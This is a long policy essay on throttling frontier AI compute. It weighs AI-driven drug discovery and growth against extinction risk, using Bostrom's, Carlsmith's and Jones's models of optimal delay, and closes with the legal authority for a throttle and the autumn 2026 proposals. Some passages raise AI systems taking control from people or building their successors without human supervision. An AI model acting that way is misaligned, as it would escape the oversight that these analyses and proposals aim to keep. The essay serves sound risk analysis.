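The drug rentosertib is the most striking case, because Insilico used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. But only 18 patients took the dose with the best results, and the uncertainty ranges for that group and the placebo group overlap, so the effect could easily turn out smaller or absent in a larger trial.

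Zasocitinib has gone furthest. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had met its main goals in two Phase 3 trials and that it planned to apply for US approval. Calling the drug "AI-designed" overstates the role of machine learning, since its inventors also relied heavily on physics simulations. REC-994 was an existing compound that Recursion's software picked out. No regulator had approved any of the four by the end of 2025.

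Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 24 molecules that had completed Phase 1, of which 21 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In Phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which is about average. AI may so far have been better at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body than at working out which biological process to target. The Phase 2 sample is too small to establish a success rate or confirm this explanation.

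Companies found all four drugs in the table before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so none of them needed a frontier language model. The drugs show how much can be done with smaller tools, but we can infer little from them about what a much better general model could do, because drugs invented with its help would mostly be too new to have trial results.

### Would better drugs make trials faster?

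Insilico had a molecule ready for testing in early 2021, about 18 months after choosing its target. It then took more than three and a half years to get the first Phase 2a results. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts the typical time for a drug candidate to get through the regulatory pipeline at 7 to 8 years. In October 2026, Altman said he hoped AI would identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within a couple of years (EconoTimes, *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years*, 2026). At the typical pace, a candidate identified in 2028 would reach patients in about 2035 or 2036.

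Amodei expects more effective drugs to get through trials and approval faster. Many trials are large and slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect a small benefit. When something works very well, regulators can approve it quickly, as they did with the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 after nine months. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that trials might eventually take one year.

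Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. About a tenth of drugs that enter trials succeed. If AI doubled that share, companies would get twice as many approved drugs from the same number of trials, but they would still need to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to run its course.

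Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, where the cost of trials is a bigger obstacle to new drugs than the risk of failure. Researchers have an unusually good animal model of the disease in rats, and 83.7 percent of Phase 3 trials succeed, against an average of 57.8 percent across diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage trials. Fractures are fairly rare even in people at high risk, so to prove that a drug prevents them, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

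The COVID-19 vaccines fit Teslo's argument too. The companies enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers during a pandemic, so within months enough of them had caught the virus to show whether a vaccine worked. A drug against ageing might take decades to test, even if it worked just as well.

But Amodei is right that effective drugs need smaller trials. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, a drug that prevented 80 percent of fractures would need about a fifth as many patients as one that prevented 40 percent. A trial of 13,000 people would shrink to about 2,500, which would make the investment much more attractive. The company could also keep the trial large and finish sooner, although regulators would still want to know about long-term side effects. The difficulty is designing such good drugs. Teslo argues that AI systems will need far more data from human patients to do so, and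 that only trials can provide it.

Both want to reform the rules. Amodei suggests that regulators prepare to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests. Teslo recommends wider use of surrogate endpoints, which are early biological signs that reliably predict a later benefit. Bone density, for example, can be measured instead of fractures, though researchers spent 12 years getting regulators to accept it. She also points to Australia, where an ethics committee can approve early trials without the regulator's prior permission. According to informal interviews with industry leaders, this lets trials start about twice as fast as in the United States. Governments could make all these changes during a pause in frontier training.

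A throttle can still harm patients even when trials are slow. If a drug needs eight years of testing, inventing it a year later delays its arrival by a year. Trials absorb that delay only if other candidates are already waiting to be tested. Suppose that hospitals and regulators can test 100 drugs a year and AI helps companies propose 150. After four years, 200 candidates are waiting. If a throttle then stopped all new proposals for a year, trials would continue at full capacity and 100 candidates would still be waiting at the end of it. Patients would lose only the difference in quality between the drugs they got and the better ones that would have been tested first.

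Amodei expects such a queue, warning that without reform, AI will "jam or overload" the approval system. If he is right, a temporary limit on compute would lead to fewer deaths than the simple argument implies, at least until governments fix that system. If they fix it first, the limit would lead to more deaths.

### A virtual biologist

The developers' best reply is that this argument takes too narrow a view of AI. Amodei describes powerful AI as a "virtual biologist" that does everything a biologist does, including inventing methods, designing experiments and directing people or robots to carry them out. On this view, specialised models can't do this, so their low compute needs are irrelevant.

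He argues that more than half of the progress in biology may come from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or the number of experiments. Many could also have been made sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If scientists have missed hundreds of similar connections, a very capable general model could find many of them at once.

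This is the strongest part of Amodei's case, but most of the evidence is indirect. Successful discoveries look obvious in hindsight, and nobody keeps a list of the equally promising ideas that failed. Amodei also lists things that intelligence can't easily speed up, such as growing cells, following patients and collecting missing data, so he very much doubts that AI could produce a century of progress in one year.

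Research on AI itself offers better evidence that general models can speed up research. METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. But AI developers run their experiments on computers, often in hours or days, and can repeat them as often as their chips allow, while a biologist who needs to know how a drug affects mice over six months has to wait that long for the result. Altman's hopes for biology rest partly on AI's progress in difficult mathematics, where researchers don't need experiments.

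In biology, it can also be hard to tell how much a model has contributed. Suppose a company credited its model with discovering a new enzyme, and a research group replied that it had studied the enzyme for years and shared its findings with the model.

Both accounts could be true, because a model can help with a discovery after someone gives it the crucial clue. The strength of the evidence would depend on what the model contributed that the group didn't already know. To establish that, the company would have to show what information the model had at each stage, and outside biologists would have to judge which step was new. Without these checks, such a claim would be weak evidence that a general model can find the next CRISPR by itself.

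Even if the model deserved full credit, such a discovery would support both sides. It would suggest that general models were starting to make real contributions to biology, as Amodei predicts. But a limit on future training runs would not take away a model that already existed. A new enzyme would also be a long way from a treatment, as the history of CRISPR shows.

In November 2026, OpenAI's Brockman said he expected AI to bring real results in biology and the treatment of disease within 12 to 18 months, according to Semana's *Brockman, presidente de OpenAI, sorprendió con declaración inesperada sobre la IA* (2026). He also said death might become a choice, but did not explain how or when. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, has said that some AI researchers are so sure a cure for cancer is coming that they have gone back to unhealthy habits. He considers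 this a mass delusion.

### How much compute would a virtual biologist need?

If Amodei is right that the greatest benefits require a model well beyond today's, developers would probably need more compute to build it soon. Amodei points to more than a decade of evidence for scaling laws, the regular improvement in general abilities as developers use more compute. He thinks another year or two of that trend would probably produce powerful AI.

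In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Going from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would add no more than going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, although it would take 500 times as much additional compute. But Altman also claims that the value of each additional unit of intelligence rises extremely fast, which would be true if, for example, no model below some level could explain Alzheimer's disease. He gives no measurements to support this, and nobody knows where such a level might be.

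Developers can also reach a given level of capability with less compute as their methods improve. If efficiency tripled each year, they could make up a tenfold shortfall in about two years. A cap would therefore probably delay a virtual biologist for years, but not prevent it.

Running a finished model also takes compute. Amodei imagines millions of copies working at once on the same chips that trained the model. A throttle on all chips would leave developers able to run far fewer copies, even if the model already existed. If only training runs were capped, they could use all their chips for medical research once a good enough model was available.

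This also means a throttle can't easily separate the greatest medical benefits from the greatest dangers. A model that can plan years of biological research without much help might also be able to plan an attack or improve its successors. In a November post reported in Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*, Amodei wrote that AI systems designing cancer drugs on their own could save lives, but that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. By his account, medicine doesn't require fully automated AI research, which is the first thing many advocates want a throttle to stop. Automated AI research might still bring a virtual biologist sooner, and the lives that could save would have to be weighed against the added risk.

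### Economic growth

Developers also promise much faster economic growth. Amodei describes growth of 20 percent a year in developing countries as a "dream scenario", with half coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from new technology. He thinks this could raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person within 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 per person, growth of 20 percent a year would raise income to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so it would approach China's level of roughly $13,000 only at the end of that range. Population growth would delay this further. He is less confident about growth than about medicine, because corruption, weak institutions and politics hold back poor economies, and intelligence may not fix these problems.

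Only part of this growth depends on better models. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes the value of AI infrastructure as "more capable intelligence, available to more people, at a lower cost". A cap on training runs would slow improvements in capability but have less effect on availability and cost, since companies could still build data centres, run existing models more cheaply and find new uses for them. Over a few years, growth may depend as much on how quickly ordinary businesses reorganise their work as on how good the newest model is.

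A long limit would do more economic harm than a short one because growth compounds. If better models would have added even one percentage point a year to growth, an economy would be about 10 percent smaller after a decade without them, leaving less money for hospitals and everything else. These losses are a serious argument against a permanent cap, but a much weaker one against a throttle that governments hold in reserve and use for a year or two.

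### Keeping authoritarian states from leading

Amodei argues that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI, both to defend themselves and to influence how the rest of the world uses it. This argument doesn't depend on AI curing any disease. He believes powerful AI will be the main source of military and economic strength, and that it could help a dictatorship watch and control its people permanently. A country three years behind, he writes, might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

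This is a strong objection to a throttle that only the United States applies. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and China could catch up if American developers stopped. That lead is much shorter than the three years in his comparison, but it could still matter if AI systems began to improve each other quickly.

The objection is much weaker against a throttle that applies to both the United States and China. If each kept the same fraction of its compute and neither cheated, the United States would still have more chips and better models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Amodei seems to have in mind a pause that China doesn't join, and asks him to say whether he would want one that included everyone. Amodei would then have two reasons left to oppose a pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz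 complains that Amodei asserts the second without explaining why he believes it.

Amodei also supports limiting compute in China, since he wants the United States and its allies to tighten export controls on chips sold there. If less compute always meant fewer cures, these controls would lead to deaths too, including in China. Amodei could answer that China's government might use the chips for repression or war, and that democracies could share the medicines they discover. That may be a good answer, but by giving it he would concede that a government can have good reason to limit compute even if this delays some benefits.

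An American lead also wouldn't by itself keep AI out of the wrong hands. Amodei worries that democratic governments could use AI to entrench their own power, and that AI companies could become powerful enough to capture the state. He wants checks on both, including a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Those protections would take time to become law, and American developers would have to keep their lead in the meantime.

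## How much delay is a reduction in catastrophic risk worth?

If the developers are right that advanced AI would prevent a large share of the world's deaths, people would die because a throttle delayed it. The throttle could also save lives if people used the extra time to make AI less likely to kill everyone. We can compare the two effects by estimating how much safer AI has to become during each year of delay to make up for the deaths the delay causes.

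### The break-even point

About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion alive. Let s be the share of these deaths that advanced AI would prevent. A year's delay then costs 60 million × s lives. If it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by d, it saves 8.2 billion × d lives on average. The delay saves more lives than it costs when:

d > (60 million ÷ 8.2 billion) × s ≈ 0.73% × s

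If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.73 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 9.27 percent. The break-even reduction is 0.37 points if AI would prevent half of all deaths, and 0.07 points if it would prevent a tenth.

The same calculation applies to shorter delays. If every developer matched Anthropic's six-week delay and all the benefits arrived six weeks late, up to 7 million people would die who could have lived. The delay would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.08 percentage points. It would cause fewer deaths if cures are already awaiting trials, or if specialised models would find them anyway.

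The calculation is crude because it treats the benefits of going ahead as certain, although they arrive only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. At a 20 percent risk, correcting for this lowers the break-even point by a fifth, to about 0.59 points.

It also counts the death of a child and the death of a 90-year-old equally. Suppose each person AI saved would live another 10 years, while the average person alive has 40 years left. A year's delay would then lose up to 600 million years of life, and each percentage point cut from extinction risk would save an expected 3.3 billion or so, so the break-even point would fall to 0.18 percentage points. But if AI could stop people ageing, someone who died during the delay would lose centuries of life, just as a victim of the catastrophe would, and the break-even point would go back up to roughly 0.73.

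The sum leaves out everyone not yet born, whose lives extinction would also prevent. It also leaves out the great harm AI could do without killing everyone, for example by taking control away from people. A delay that made such outcomes less likely would be worth more than the sum implies.

On the other hand, d may be zero. If nobody makes AI any safer during the year, the delay saves no one and still causes up to 60 million deaths.

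### How long to wait for safer AI

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but the disease will be fatal without it, and a later operation might be safer. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, of whom 170,000 die every day.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people must choose between launching superintelligence now and never having it. Without it, they live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, and they live about another 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of immediate death is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Both limits are high because the only alternative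 in this model is to give up superintelligence forever, and Bostrom does not recommend accepting such risks.

His next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. They should launch once the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, m₁ is the chance afterwards, and r is the rate at which the catastrophic risk from launching it shrinks. At the best time to launch, the safety gained by waiting a little longer just offsets the lives lost during the wait. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent and shrinks by a tenth of its current level each year, the best time comes after about eight months, when the risk reaches 18.6 percent.

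Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, disputes the 2.5 percent in a March 2026 essay on restraining AI development. He uses 0.75 percent, based on 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. His figure is more accurate for short delays, since at 2.5 percent about 205 million people would die each year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom gets his rate by dividing 1 by the 40 years the average person has left, but most people alive are fairly young, so most of their deaths are decades away. For a delay of several decades, Carlsmith's rate would be too low because today's population would grow old.

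Carlsmith also does the calculation for civilisation as a whole. He assumes a 0.1 percent chance each year that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, causes an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. For people who care mainly about future generations, this risk is the main danger of waiting.

The table shows what Bostrom's formula gives for each rate, again with a risk that starts at 20 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year. The last row assumes that superintelligence would eliminate the other existential risks.

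| Yearly cost of waiting | Launch when the risk from AI reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die (Bostrom) | 18.6% | 8 months |
| 0.75% of people die (Carlsmith) | 6.0% | 11 years |
| 0.1% chance of another existential catastrophe (Carlsmith) | 0.9% | 29 years |

Bostrom and Carlsmith therefore disagree mostly about how much is lost with each year of waiting. Carlsmith concludes that a delay of at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, would probably be worth it if governments could start and stop it sensibly. He doubts that safety research would keep reducing the risk fast enough for decades. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds a similar split, in which humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent and selfish people who want to survive should accept even more.

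The speed of safety research affects the best length of delay as much as the death rate does. With the death rate Bostrom assumes and a starting risk of 20 percent, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a wait of 2.6 years if research halves the risk each year. The wait falls to 1.3 years if research removes nine-tenths of the risk each year, because little risk soon remains. If research removes only a hundredth each year, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay.

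Some of the other inputs depend on people's preferences. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the optimal wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, the optimal wait drops to zero.

### Wealth and longer lives

The case for accepting a large risk depends heavily on AI making people live longer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows that the acceptable risk is much smaller if AI only makes them richer.

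Jones starts from the value that a typical American puts on a year of life, which is about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. Suppose each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 2 percent risk of extinction. That risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption (2 percent × 6), which is more than the 10 percent gain, so people shouldn't use the AI at all. At a 1 percent risk, the equivalent loss is only 6 percent, so they should start using it. But as they get richer, their lives become more valuable to them, and eventually they should stop.

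In Jones's model, how soon people should stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer, a rate economists call γ. If γ is 1, they should use the AI for 40 years, by which time they have run a one-in-three risk of extinction and, if they survive, are 55 times richer. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent. Jones made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

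In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once. AI raises economic growth from 2 percent to 10 percent a year and may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Value of γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Economists mostly use values of γ above 1, which limit how good a year of life can be, however rich people become. At a γ of 2, even infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9 percent to 7.1 percent. Longer lives add years instead of making each one richer, so they justify accepting a much larger risk.

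The faster growth that developers promise would therefore justify only a small risk of extinction. If smaller or existing models could provide most of the increase in lifespan, the added benefit of superintelligence would be mainly faster growth, and the acceptable risk would fall back towards the figures in the middle column.

Neither of Jones's models includes the option of waiting for safer AI, though he notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and corrected an error in the code in August 2025. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

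Bostrom, Jones and Carlsmith all accept some risk of extinction and see a delay as worthwhile only while it makes AI safer. A high risk therefore justifies a throttle only if someone is reducing that risk during the delay.

### When a delay buys the most safety

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest when developers have built a system that can do anything a person can but haven't yet deployed it widely. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, and could use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

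If the risk starts at 20 percent, it falls to about 10.5 percent after 1.3 years. Launching then is optimal in Bostrom's model. It is also optimal with Carlsmith's lower death rate if people don't discount the future, because another year would remove only about half a percentage point of risk.

By the break-even sum, a longer throttle would be worse in this scenario. The first 1.3 years remove 9.5 points of risk, and the deaths during that time are equivalent to at most 1 point. Extending the delay to five years would remove only 1.8 more points, while the additional deaths would be equivalent to as many as 2.7 points. The scenario is invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever researchers solve the easiest problems first.

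Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, people should speed up development until the system exists and then pause. This supports having the ability to throttle later but not throttling now. But it assumes that people will recognise the right moment and still be able to stop. MIRI's objection to limits on training applies here, since they come too late once a dangerous model exists. Carlsmith gives another reason to pause earlier, which is that the world may become more dangerous as AI helps more people make biological weapons.

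A badly designed throttle can waste the time it provides. Safety researchers also need chips and advanced models, so cutting all compute would slow them down too. To avoid this, a throttle could reserve compute for published safety research, as the AI Futures Project proposes. Carlsmith likewise wants any restraint to leave room for safety research, including research done by AI systems, and to include a way to approve further development once it is safe enough.

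Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If governments exempt national security, development may move into the military, with less public scrutiny. An overhang could make progress more explosive when the pause ends. In these cases, a delay could leave the world in more danger than before, in addition to the lives lost because of it.

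### The value of being able to wait

Preparing a throttle costs money but doesn't delay any cures. It also lets governments decide whether to use it later, when they know more about the risk. Economists call this benefit option value.

Suppose the next generation of AI is equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, or dangerous, with a 30 percent chance. A year of safety research would remove a tenth of the risk in either case, and AI would prevent all deaths if it went well. If governments always delayed for a year, they would reduce the risk by an average of 1.55 percentage points and save a net 67 million lives on average. If they delayed only when the AI was dangerous, the average would rise to a net 93 million, because they wouldn't waste a year on AI that was fairly safe.

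This advantage depends on reliable warning signs. If the signs appeared in only half of the dangerous cases, a throttle held in reserve would save about 47 million lives, fewer than delaying every time. In this example, holding the throttle in reserve does better only if the signs appear in at least 72 percent of dangerous cases, and false alarms would raise that threshold.

Bostrom studies the value of warnings in more detail by assuming that developers run a safety test each time research has reduced the risk by another fifth. The AI fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk, so a system with a 30 percent chance of killing everyone would pass a test 70 percent of the time. Even such weak tests help. In one scenario, developers with tests wait 3 years on average instead of 1.5, and the average risk at launch falls from 15.1 percent to 11.5 percent. In another, good results let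 them launch about two years sooner at a slightly higher risk. Tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, as Bostrom points out, and a throttle prepared in advance would give them the ability to do so.

Carlsmith calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is quite strong. People who disagree about whether to slow AI today can still support this preparation if they think future evidence might change their minds.

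### Does any slowdown cost lives?

Some opponents of restraint hold that any slowdown of AI leads to deaths. Their best argument is that disease kills people every day, whereas nobody can measure the chance that AI will cause extinction. The old and the sick may not survive even a short delay. Bostrom adds that old, sick or poor people have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour launching sooner.

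If AI is as useful as developers say, a slowdown would probably allow some deaths that AI would have prevented, but it could also give researchers time to reduce the risk of extinction. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent and a year of research would remove a tenth of it, a year's delay lowers the chance by 0.1 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if AI would have prevented less than about a seventh of all deaths that year. If the chance is 10 percent, the same delay lowers it by 1 point and is worthwhile even if AI would have prevented every death. People who reject all delay therefore need to argue that the risk is small or that research won't reduce it, and neither claim follows from the fact that nobody can measure the risk.

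Some people admit that humanity's survival might require slowing down but still oppose it. Carlsmith writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in the cases where slowing down is necessary.

He also doubts that Bostrom's model describes what people want. If it did, they should be obsessed with living long enough to benefit from superintelligence. Most aren't, and it isn't clear that this is a mistake. Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he turns 65. He finds accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

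An old person might also accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, who have more years to lose. Bostrom replies that young people care about their parents and grandparents too, so these concerns roughly cancel out.

### Can any benefit justify the risk?

Others hold that no benefit in the near future could justify risking extinction. A delayed cure still arrives, but extinction is permanent and would prevent every later generation from existing. On this view, even very many deaths during a delay are a small loss compared with all the lives that could follow. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his analysis and says that finding the best timing overall would require considering them. In the LessWrong discussion of his paper, one critic predicted that people would cite it as general support for acceleration anyway.

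Jones's results partly support this view. If AI makes people richer but doesn't extend their lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as society gives more weight to the future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises instead, reaching 91 percent with a γ of 2 and very little discounting, because future people would live longer too. In a simpler example, Jones assumes a constant number of births and no discounting. Doubling life expectancy would then double the total amount of life in every generation, so someone who wanted to maximise that total would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction.

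These figures depend on the assumption that society must develop AI now or never. If it can instead wait a year and develop AI at a lower risk, future generations lose almost nothing, because all but the earliest of them would still live longer. Jones's results therefore give someone who cares mostly about the distant future a reason not to give up AI forever, but no reason to rush its development.

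A better reply is that waiting is dangerous too. At Carlsmith's 0.1 percent a year, a 50-year delay would carry about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI. If superintelligence would have prevented that catastrophe, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts AI risk by at least 5 percentage points, which is impossible if AI risk is only 1 percent. Carlsmith therefore thinks it is a mistake to demand something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes. He also warns that the first years after superintelligence might still be dangerous, which would weaken the case against waiting. A throttle of one or two years would add only about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of other existential risk, so even someone who cared only about future generations could support it if it made AI slightly safer.

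## Who could legitimately order a throttle?

A throttle could save lives on balance and still be illegitimate. Suppose engineers at a cloud company feared a disaster and secretly switched off the chips that an AI developer rents from the company. They might be right about the danger, but nobody would have given them authority over the developer or the millions of people who use its models.

### What makes an order legitimate

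Whoever orders a throttle should already have the legal authority to do so. The people the throttle burdens, or their representatives, should have agreed to that authority. Officials should follow a fair procedure by giving reasons, treating similar cases alike and letting people challenge the order. The results should also justify the burden. A throttle that gave nobody time to make AI safer would fail this test even if it passed the others.

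In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal object to the common focus on results in writing about AI governance. They assume that legitimacy requires at least a "democratic minimum": roughly, that people subject to a power should have an equal chance to influence it. They conclude that much of today's global AI governance falls short.

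Legislators have no time to vote during an emergency, but they can vote on the rules beforehand. US regulators can close a failing bank without asking Congress, because Congress has already decided who may do so and on what grounds. A throttle could work the same way within one country, but it would be harder to arrange across borders because there is no elected world legislature to set the rules.

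### What the law allows now

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models against attack and report serious incidents, according to Business Standard. If a model still poses a serious risk, the European Commission can restrict its availability or make the developer withdraw it from the European market. But the Act doesn't cover research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission couldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model.

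In the United States, Congress has passed no law that lets officials halt the training of an AI model. Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither law limits how fast models may improve.

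Presidents also have broad emergency powers, though none fits a throttle well. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can decide how companies allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A government lawyer might argue that it also lets the president move chips from training to defence work, but Congress wrote the Act mainly to increase production, and using it to stop production would invite a lawsuit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers threats that come largely from abroad, so it would hardly apply to a model that an American company trains in Tennessee. An older power to close wire communications facilities applies only in war or under the threat of war, and an AI data centre may not count as such a facility.

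President Truman tried something similar in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within eight weeks, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A president who closed AI data centres under a stretched reading of an old law could expect the same legal challenge. The order might last long enough to interrupt one dangerous training run, but probably not for the one to two years that Buterin's soft pause would take.

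The US government has clearer legal authority over compute abroad than at home, because export law lets it decide which foreign buyers may get American chips. New US rules on remote access to chips led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Under US law, the government can therefore limit a Malaysian company's access to chips more easily than a Californian company's, even though Malaysians cannot vote in US elections.

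Four nonprofits have asked a court to act instead. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want an immediate order banning the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue, among other things, that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

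State governments have gone to court too. In September, Florida asked a judge, who has yet to rule, to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, seeking an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

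A court does well on procedure, since a judge hears both sides, gives reasons and can be overruled on appeal. But a single judge in San Francisco would be deciding for five companies' users around the world, under a law that was not written with superintelligence in mind. The order the nonprofits want would also be a pause rather than a throttle.

### Companies, governments and international bodies

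A company can lawfully idle its own chips, but it has no authority over its rivals'. Competitors who agree to restrict output may break antitrust law, so they would probably want the government's permission before slowing down together. Executives answer to owners and investors, not to the public, and the leading ones don't claim the authority to decide alone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer". Amodei says nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

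A national government has a better claim. If Congress passed a throttle law, Americans' elected representatives would have voted for it, and Americans could challenge it in court. But Americans make up only about 4 percent of the world's population, and American models have users almost everywhere. Domestic laws often affect foreigners, and this alone doesn't make the laws illegitimate. It is harder to defend a government that uses its influence over chip suppliers to throttle data centres in countries that have refused to join the scheme.

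An agreement between the United States and China would produce the best results, since each would worry less about the other racing ahead. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which is hard to get but would give the throttle firm domestic support. China's government could also consent, but its citizens can't vote it out if they disagree. A treaty would also bind only the countries that join it, and these two together have about a fifth of the world's people.

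The UN Security Council is the only existing body that could lawfully order every country to act. It can declare a threat to international peace and adopt measures that bind all UN members. In 2004 it required them to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. But it has only 15 members, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could never impose a throttle on either country against that country's will. The General Assembly represents every member state but can generally only make recommendations.

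None of these candidates does well on every test, but they could divide the responsibility. National legislatures could authorize the throttle by law in advance, a treaty could coordinate those laws, and an international technical body could decide only whether the agreed conditions had been met. Voters in democracies would then have some influence over the rule, and the experts who applied it would have little freedom to change it.

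### Three proposals from autumn 2026

The main proposals of autumn 2026 would give the power to limit AI to very different people.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government agency | Not settled; the standards would be shared among developers | Congress, then a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| What triggers a limit | A model reaches a capability threshold without matching safety and security | A model reaches a capability threshold without sufficient safeguards | The bill becomes law |
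| What stops | Training, internal use or release of the model | Progress beyond the threshold | Advanced AI development until federal rules exist; superintelligence permanently |
| Legal force | Mandatory | None specified | Mandatory, with up to 20 years in prison |

Amodei set out five principles for a law covering frontier developers. Developers would have to assess a new model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, not only when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block those that posed an unacceptable risk. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that regulators would have to follow a clear procedure to block a model. Outside evaluators would get access similar to an employee's. The fourth principle is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend,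 before a developer could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Safety work would be exempt. The fifth would let regulators block models that reached a capability threshold without meeting the safety standards for it.

The waiting period would restrict research less than its length suggests. A developer that finished a major new model every six months would have to keep its newest model out of capabilities research a third to half of the time, but could still use the previous one. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams (2026).

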